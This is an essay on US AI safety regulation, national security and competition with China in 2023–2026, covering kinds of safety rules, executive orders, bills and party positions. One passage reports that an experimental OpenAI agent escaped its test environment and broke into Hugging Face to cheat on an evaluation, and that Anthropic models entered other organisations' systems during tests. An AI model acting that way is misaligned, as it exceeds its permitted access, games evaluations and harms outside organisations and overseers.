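# AI safety regulation, national security and competition between states

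## Three goals and the kinds of safety rule set against them

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules that governments use to try to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The same governments want their AI companies to prosper, their armed forces to have the best tools and their country to stay ahead of its rivals. In the United States, which wants to stay ahead of China, these goals publicly conflicted with safety regulation on 21 May 2026, when President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on testing AI models hours before the ceremony. He did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reported. Twelve days later he signed a version that provides for 30 days of voluntary government testing before release, down from 90 in the draft, according to Sheehan's *Trump’s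 AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026).

### Three goals under one word

When Trump and most people who argue about AI policy in Washington speak of a single lead, they combine at least three goals. The first is commercial innovation, the ability of companies to build better products and sell them. The second is military and intelligence capability, which is what the armed forces and spy agencies can do with AI, whether or not anyone else can buy the same tools. The third is the lead over a rival state, which is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually given in months. A country can do well on one of these goals and badly on another. Its companies may earn a great deal from office software that adds nothing to its defence, and its lead can grow even when everyone slows down, if the rival slows down more.

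People who agree that America must win can therefore want opposite policies. At a Washington conference covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share, a measure that favours selling American technology everywhere, including China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the same audience that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

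An export restriction of June 2026 served one goal at the expense of another. On 12 June the Commerce Department, concerned about national security, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, including American customers, and they stayed off for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected research as well as sales.

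### Frontier models, evaluations and regulation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most base it on the computing power used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The European Union's heaviest duties start at a tenth of that, 10^25 operations.

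Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine regulatory frameworks, uses public estimates from May 2026 and finds only three models above California's threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier, is not among them, perhaps because there was no good estimate for it. A Senate bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, instead defines a frontier model by its performance on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. This definition is closer to what legislators worry about, but a developer cannot know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

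Safety evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a simulated biological attack. Testers ask novices to carry out a core sequence of steps, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with access succeed. In pre-release testing, a government or another outside body runs a safety evaluation before the public gets the model.

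Safety regulation here means binding rules against severe harm. American bills set high thresholds for such harm. CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and of $1 billion in damages. Voluntary arrangements fall outside this definition, but any ranking of burdens should include them because governments and companies offer them as the alternative to law.

### Delaying training and delaying release

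A model has its abilities from the end of training, whether or not its developer later releases it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's own risk assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers. An unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, while the models available to customers, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8% and 50.3%.

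A rule that delays a release by a month costs the developer a month of sales. It does not reduce what the country's best laboratory can do, and the developer can still use the model to build the next one. Military capability may even improve if the testers work for an intelligence agency and see the model first. But a rule that delays training delays advances at the frontier and directly shortens the country's lead, unless its rival loses time too.

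A long enough release delay also delays training, because sales pay for the next training run. A delay of three or four weeks seems unlikely to do this, but an approval process with no deadline might.

Developers impose both delays on themselves. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in late September 2026. A day later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was pacing its progress, which "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The halted rollout cost OpenAI sales, while a decision not to train a model means that nobody gets the abilities it would have had.

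### Eight kinds of rule by burden

The ranking below orders rules by how much calendar time each can take from a developer. Ranking them by legal force would give a slightly different order, since a compulsory audit is placed lower here than a test that a company can refuse.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Effect on the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Explain in public how it finds and limits severe risks | Paperwork only |
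| Reporting incidents | Tell the authorities about serious incidents by a deadline | Paperwork only |
| Outside audit | Let independent auditors check its safety practices | Paperwork and staff time; delays release only if the audit must come first |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing by law; it may give the government early access | Delays release by days or weeks, if the company agrees |
| Mandatory testing | Hand the model over before release | Delays release, usually by a fixed period |
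| Licensing | Obtain the government's approval | Delays release for as long as approval takes; delays training if the licence covers it |
| Limit on pace | Keep gains in capability below a set rate | Delays training |
| Ban | Stop building, or stop offering, a class of systems | Ends training or release while the ban lasts |

SB 53 is the standard example of a light safety rule. A developer must publish a framework that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and governs internal use of its models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this approach "very light-touch", and that seems fair. A draft federal bill with similar duties would require a yearly review of the framework and a transparency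 report no later than the day of release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under such rules, only an unfinished document could delay a launch. Rules this light also have support among conservatives. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

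The burden of incident reporting depends on the deadline and on what counts as an incident. According to CSIS, American state bills usually allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would set the limit at 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, so a developer would also have to watch for near misses.

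Outside audits have met far more resistance. In July 2025 California legislators added to SB 53 a requirement to retain outside evaluators, but they removed it before the bill passed. New York legislators dropped a similar requirement from their law after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition, while Illinois kept its requirement. Yet in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord with Trump that includes an independent external auditor for each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Rugaber and colleagues reported. Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. The dispute over audits is mostly about who can enforce them and has little to do with time.

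Federal testing of AI models is currently voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, examines models for risks such as cyberattack and other misuse. Its officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, though their reviews could influence when and how a model comes out. Under the order that Trump signed in June, the testing scheme cannot be interpreted as a licence requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system, and notes that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. A company also has some reason not to refuse testing after seeing the government take two of a competitor's products off the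 market.

Warner's bill would make the access compulsory. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and the software to run them at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. It would not need the agency's approval or have to fix what the testers found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the scheme as a checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The law firm advises developers to include the access period in their launch planning. A developer that hands over the model while its own final checks are still running might not have to delay its launch.

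An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the testing to the Department of Energy and would also require it before a model reaches the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two bills differ most in their penalties. Warner's fine starts at $100,000 a day, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum at $1 million a day. A year of violations would cost at least $36.5 million under Warner's bill, which a developer with billions in revenue might choose to pay, and at least $365 million under Hawley and Blumenthal's.

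A safety rule becomes licensing when the government can block a model's release. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give the US government this power. The length of the delay depends on the regulator. China has required registration and testing before public release since 2023, and Sheehan writes that some companies there at first waited several months for an answer.

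Only a limit on pace is aimed at training itself. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through five of them. Three belong lower on the scale: risk assessment, testing with audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. The other two are pacing the frontier as a whole and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human work. Amodei runs one of the companies at that frontier and acknowledges that his advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

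A ban can apply to training a model or to releasing it. Rasser writes that the June restriction "effectively banned" two models, but it stopped their use and left Anthropic free to train others. A ban on development would also stop the training.

### The risks, and which of them are security risks

Three dangers recur in these rules. Misuse means somebody uses a model to launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. Theft means an outsider copies a model's weights and gets the finished model without paying to train it.

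Misuse and theft of AI are national-security risks, and even an administration hostile to regulation treats them as such. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by CSIS, warned against advanced technologies "being misused or stolen by malicious actors". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Sen. Warner's office (2026) also presents mandatory testing as a national-security measure. Theft could quickly erase a lead in AI, so a rule that makes developers guard their model weights protects the lead it is said to endanger, though it costs them some money and causes some inconvenience.

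Loss of control fits less neatly under national security. The coalition behind the ARI letter cites incidents in which models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes, and the owner of a hacked system suffers the same damage whether the hacker was a foreign intelligence service or a runaway program. Armies have their own reasons not to want weapons they can't control. But the benchmark set up by the June order measures models' cyber abilities, not their tendency to act against their operators. The European Union's code of practice also covers harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which are serious but mostly not matters of national security.

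The conflict is harder to avoid because some of these dangers arise before a model is released. A test before release can catch misuse by future customers, but a model can be stolen or get out of control while it is still inside the company. The coalition therefore also wants models examined before internal use. Developers use their newest models to build the next ones, so this check would slow research as well as sales. The rules that best address loss of control may be the ones that most reduce a lead over rivals.

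"Regulation" in this debate covers both a requirement to publish a document on a website and a halt to training, and a sound objection to the halt may not apply to the publication requirement. The question is which rules conflict with which goal, and by how much.

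## How Washington moved from bipartisan safety work to racing, and partly back

Washington has changed its position twice since 2023 on whether safety rules endanger American leadership in AI. In 2023, leading politicians of both parties said such rules supported that leadership. The second Trump administration treated them as obstacles from its first day. In 2026, after a model with unusual hacking skills alarmed its officials, the administration restored part of what it had abolished, this time as voluntary measures.

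### Guardrails as a help to innovation

In June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, presented a plan for AI legislation. "Innovation must be our north star," he said in the speech, published on the Senate Democrats' website as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that innovation depended on safety, because if people did not trust companies to develop AI safely, their distrust would slow innovation or even halt it. He also said that companies could not be left to solve the problem alone, because a company might not add guardrails if its competitors did not have to. This is a race dynamic, in which each developer cuts precautions because it fears that a rival will overtake it.

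Schumer thought ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for the subject. He invited developers, scientists, trade unionists and sceptics to a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he organised with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The subjects ranged from copyright to "guarding against doomsday scenarios", so loss of control was on the Senate's agenda from the start.

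In the June speech, Schumer also warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game", and concluded that America should write its own rules quickly. He opposed making companies reveal how their algorithms work, partly because adversaries could use the information. He opened the ninth forum, held on 6 December 2023 to discuss national security, by talking about competition with the Chinese government, according to *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023). Most of his questions that day were about getting ahead: how the Pentagon could obtain the most advanced systems, how to encourage start-ups to work on defence, and what adversaries might do "if we let them get ahead on advanced AI".

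The strictest proposal of the period also came from both parties. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed that an independent body should license the developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", and gave GPT-4 as an example. The body could audit developers, which would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting to get a licence. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), also calls for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. Blumenthal and Hawley evidently thought the United States could regulate its own developers strictly while competing with China.

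None of this became law. Agreeing on principles was fairly easy because they did not settle who would run the licensing body or how long it could take to decide. In May 2024 the forums led to a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Schumer and his three partners supported $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most of the lawmaking to Senate committees. A narrower bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got through committee. In September 2026 the two were still working on its successor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

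### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

On 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more detailed definition, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was a thousand times lower.

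A covered developer had to tell the government how it protected its model weights and how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The order listed four concerns: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But until the government issued guidance on testing, a developer had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

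Biden, too, had foreign rivals in mind. Under emergency powers against foreign hackers, he told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. He also wanted the United States to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", and to create "a fair, open, and competitive" market for AI, and he plainly thought he could pursue all these aims at once.

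The order's burden on model developers was mostly paperwork and fell on very few of them, though critics would later call the order a barrier to innovation. The three models that CSIS estimated to be above the threshold of 10^26 operations all came out after the order had lapsed, although some developers may have had to file reports while they were still training such models.

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, an office inside its standards agency that would develop tests for advanced models. Congress had passed no law establishing the institute or the reporting duties in Biden's executive order, so a new president could undo both. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. By then the two parties no longer agreed, as they had in 2023, on the only federal safety measure that bound developers.

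### From safety to dominance in 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows the revocation as item (ggg) in a list, almost sixty places down. Trump had called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported.

Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. The word "safe" appears in the new order only in the title of Biden's. Trump also demanded AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That complaint fits the passages on equity and civil rights in Biden's order much better than those on weapons and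 hacking, but Trump revoked the whole order.

"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told a summit of world leaders in Paris on 11 February, as Nover reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been called the AI Safety Summit. Vance added that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

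In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the office continued to test models for security risks. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the AI Race*. The plan had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. One of its stated goals was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The plan also addressed the dangers of misuse and theft.

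This reversal came from the election of a new president, not from any new finding about the risks of AI. He and his advisers saw safety rules as part of a larger problem of government interference. Congress only partly followed them. In the same month as the Action Plan, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

In 2026, by contrast, new evidence changed minds. In April Anthropic presented Mythos, a model that could find major flaws in software and that the company considered too dangerous for public release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Scripps News reported in *Trump delays AI order signing, cites concern over US tech edge* that concern spread through the banking industry and other institutions, followed by a push for the government to vet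 the most powerful systems. CIO Dive wrote that Mythos "upended the White House's calculus on AI". Officials who had spent a year removing safety duties drafted an order that would let the government examine models before release.

When Trump called off the signing on 21 May to protect the lead over China, he told reporters in the Oval Office that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes these remarks at the greatest length. Some of its four anonymous sources also gave a more ordinary explanation, that several chief executives the White House expected at the ceremony could not come.

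A third account, Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), reported that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology industry leaders. Defense One (2026) likewise attributed the collapse of the first version to industry complaints of overregulation. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that officials had already briefed the companies on the order.

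The order that Trump signed on 2 June shortened the review, whose length technology executives and some of his advisers had objected to, CIO Dive reported. Scheduling conflicts could explain a delay of a few days, but not this change to the text. Trump may well have believed that the draft would help China, but the part he changed was the one that would have delayed American companies the most.

Even in its shorter form, the order was a clear change of course, which Cameron called a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Democrats in Congress pointed out that Trump and his team had earlier rejected some of its core provisions. The order also differed from Biden's policy, which had required developers to submit the results of their own tests. Trump instead asked for access to the models themselves, but only from developers who agreed to give it. The government can learn more from a cooperative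 company this way than it could under Biden's order, but it learns nothing from a company that refuses.

The administration also kept the goal of racing. In the June order, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), it still promises to enhance "our global AI dominance", now together with national security. But it had changed its view of one risk. Its security officials knew how to think about the danger of a model that could break into banks and power companies.

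### The summer's incidents and the September alarm

Officials had worried about what users might do with Mythos. The incidents of that summer raised the fear that a model might do harm without any user asking. In July an experimental OpenAI agent, without being told to, got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models, too, had entered other organisations' systems during tests. When three members of the House founded a group on AI safety in November, they cited these events as the reason Congress needed to act, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

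In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

Trump's first answer, given to reporters in Ireland on 13 September, did not rule out safeguards. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he said, before blaming unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins".

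A day later Trump was less accommodating. He wrote on social media that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres made only China happy, and ended with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). By then the dispute had become international news, judging by the headline of CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). In another post Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

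That addition is hard to reconcile with a policy of leaving companies alone. Trump's administration had used such power in June, when its export letter led Anthropic to switch off two models. His posts make more sense as a defence of presidential discretion. He objected much more to limits that Congress would write and courts would enforce than to control from the White House.

The slogan leaves open what winning means, but it can be used to argue against any slowdown. If the winner takes everything, slowing down for any reason helps China. Schumer had also feared losing to China in 2023, but he concluded that America needed rules sooner.

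### Republicans and Democrats reply

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, came close to Trump's position without calling the danger a hoax. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution". But he thought the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters on 15 September. He ruled out a moratorium because America would "lose our edge to China".

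Sacks wrote to Amodei and Altman that if they thought their unreleased models were frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", since they were the ones setting the frontier. A demand for regulation as a condition of slowing down would look to him like blackmail, or like a bid for rules that suited the largest companies. Basu, in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), reports that Trump's allies among venture capitalists also suspected the leading companies of trying to lock in favourable regulations.

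Sacks's challenge has some force, because OpenAI did hold back a model later that month without a law requiring it. But Schumer had anticipated the challenge three years earlier. Each company knows that if it slows down alone, it may only lose its place to a competitor. Sacks's advice works if the leading companies trust one another to slow down together, or if they are so far ahead that nobody can catch them. Otherwise, a careful company that follows it takes a loss that its less careful competitor avoids.

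In Paris, Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety, but he now told developers to stop if they were "building Frankenstein." Hashim and colleagues considered this a softer stance than Trump's. Vance spoke of the danger more seriously than before, but he still told the companies not to come to the government for regulation.

Senate Republicans were more divided. Thune, by now the majority leader, kept working with Klobuchar on a plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. He called it the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that the industry should first work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. Hawley was investigating what he called AI's "existential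 risk". He said he was glad the administration was already testing some models informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Several Republican senators told Roll Call that the group did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but agreed on little else. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for strong federal standards and independent testing. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee with subpoena power that would investigate before legislating. Basu judged that the party had no doctrine to counter Trump's.

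On 24 September, while Trump was meeting President Xi Jinping, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House moderates, urged him to coordinate with China on testing models and reporting incidents. It also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Two days later, Trump responded that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and would not cooperate with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, adds that he compared fears about AI to those about global warming.

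Yet on 29 September, Rugaber and colleagues reported, Trump announced the voluntary accord under which AI companies accept internal and external reviews. He had signed a document addressing a concern that he had called a hoax little more than two weeks earlier. The accord gave Congress no role. Trump still rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

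### What voters think, and how much they care

Opinion polls from this period show broad worry in both parties. In a poll that Politico published on 16 September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters considered this "almost certain to happen". Another survey found that 60% of the electorate believed AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

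The most useful poll question presents a tradeoff. According to Hashim and colleagues, 60% thought that the United States should slow down AI development "even if that means China gets ahead of us". This directly answers Trump's argument, though the wording somewhat favors the cautious side because it describes the slowdown as a way "to make sure it is safe", which assumes that slowing down would work. The 91% figure is much less informative, since hardly anyone opposes guardrails when the question doesn't specify what they are or what would be given up for them.

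Neither Hashim and colleagues nor Newsweek gives sample sizes or polling dates. The large majorities are probably meaningful, but differences of a few points may not be. Hashim and colleagues also report that AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters, about level with crime. A politician could therefore disagree with most voters on AI and lose few votes over it.

### The midterms and the new caucus

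Campaign money moved in the same direction as opinion. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Democratic donor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the previous quarter. Hashim and Irwin (2026) give some of the reasons in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*: an associate said Conway regretted his gift, and Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. The fund had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored a bill on shutting down dangerous models.

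Hashim and Irwin report about $8 million in recent spending by three pro-safety groups, well below Leading the Future's total. That does not quite support their conclusion that the safety coalition was willing to outspend its opponents, although the pro-safety groups were growing while Leading the Future had stalled. Some of the pro-safety money also came from the AI industry. Anthropic backs Public First, which gave $3 million to a fund supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate for Congress and longtime advocate of AI safety.

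In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. Sanders told CNN that AI had been a campaign issue all over the country, but it probably did not produce the result. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election changed who sets the agenda in Congress, but it did less to settle what voters want done about AI.

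On 19 November Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to propose legislation, endorse existing bipartisan bills, and bring in developers and independent experts to brief members when a serious incident happens. "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," Moran said, much as Schumer had in 2023. Beyer gave two new reasons for urgency, cyberattacks involving AI agents and warnings from people at AI companies.

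Smalley wrote in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulation. Counting the three co-chairs, the caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Its members include Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants developers to publish safety frameworks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The members share an interest in AI safety, but with positions this different, they will have to work much harder to agree on a bill.

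### How bipartisan the consensus was, and where the division runs now

The debate over AI in 2023 was bipartisan in tone. Senators of both parties sat in the same forums, and hardly any of them argued in public that AI needed no rules at all. They agreed that the government should do something, but agreed much less about what. Schumer's framework consisted largely of questions, and the licensing plan had only two authors. The reporting duties came from a Democratic president, and within nine months Republicans had promised to abolish them. When the agreement ended in 2025, it had produced no federal law for Trump to repeal.

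The positions of autumn 2026 are more detailed, and most of them have supporters in both parties.

| Position | Republicans | Democrats and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence or slow development | Mike Rogers, Senate candidate in Michigan | Sanders; Casar; Abdul El-Sayed, Rogers's opponent |
| Federal testing of advanced models | Hawley | Blumenthal, Cantwell |
| Power to shut a model down | Moran | Ted Lieu |
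| Duties to publish safety plans or report catastrophic risks | Obernolte, Thune | Lori Trahan, Klobuchar |
| Leave it to the industry, at least at first | Johnson, Tillis, Vance | No prominent Democrat |

In Michigan, one of the country's most closely fought states, both candidates wanted AI development to go more slowly than the president did. Rogers, an ally of Trump, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development", and El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI. In Washington, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly".

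Democrats disagree about who should do the work and whether a federal law should override state laws. Trahan wants the Commerce Department to do it, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than "the national security apparatus". Lieu would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Some Democrats dislike Trahan's bill because it would override state laws. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan would first create a joint congressional committee, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946.

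Republicans disagree about whether the danger is real enough to justify a law, and Trump's position matters more than the number of his critics. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, distrusts the effort to legislate for a different reason. He believes technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the campaigns of the lawmakers who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said.

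There is a partisan divide, but the main split is between the White House and its closest allies on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. The smaller side still has a great deal of power because Trump can veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so many more House Republicans than the eight in the caucus would have to vote against him.

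## The argument that safety rules hand the lead to a rival

Trump and his allies usually oppose binding safety rules by appealing to the contest with China. The slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" states only the end of their argument, which needs five premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings decisive economic and military power.
2. America's lead is small enough to lose.
3. Safety rules slow the developers who obey them.
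4. The rival will not slow down in return.
5. A world led by the rival would be worse than the harms that the rules prevent.

If all five premises are true, a country should put off safety rules until its lead is secure. A critic has to refute only one, but most are matters of degree. The third premise is true whether a rule delays a developer by a day or by a year, but only the longer delay is a reason to worry about China.

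### The premises and their critics

In one of the fullest recent statements of the case, the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) predicts that AI will reshape every part of national power at once, from factories to intelligence analysis, and that countries that fall behind will become dependent on foreign technology and open to coercion. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece published two weeks before Trump's second term began, described AI as probably "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei asked listeners to imagine a new country of 10 million people, each a Nobel-level expert in every field. Whoever controlled the data centre housing that country would presumably gain a great deal of power.

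People who agree that the lead over China is valuable disagree about how secure it is and whether chips or regulations will decide who keeps it. American Global Strategies believes that the United States still dominates but that China is closing the gap in every relevant field, partly by giving good models away. It thinks America has "years, not decades" to respond. Anthropic is more confident. It calls the democracies' advantage in computing power substantial and says their main task is to avoid squandering it. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden adviser who now works for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the biggest controllable factor in whether China caught up (Chhabra 2025). But American Global Strategies thinks export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful.

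Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, bluntly expressed the premise that rules slow developers when he said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri (2025) quotes the remark in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against the race argument. American Global Strategies also calls overregulation a major handicap, but its examples are mostly slow permits for data centres and power lines, copyright limits on training data, and conflicting state laws. It hardly mentions tests for dangerous abilities. It also describes the race as "a marathon, not a sprint", which makes it hard to see how a month of testing could decide the result.

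Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes this premise. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at "maybe 1-2%". This is a rough guess, and it does not cover a halt by America alone, which even the campaign group Pause AI does not mainly ask for. Still, comparing the effect of safety rules with the size of the lead is the right way to test the premise.

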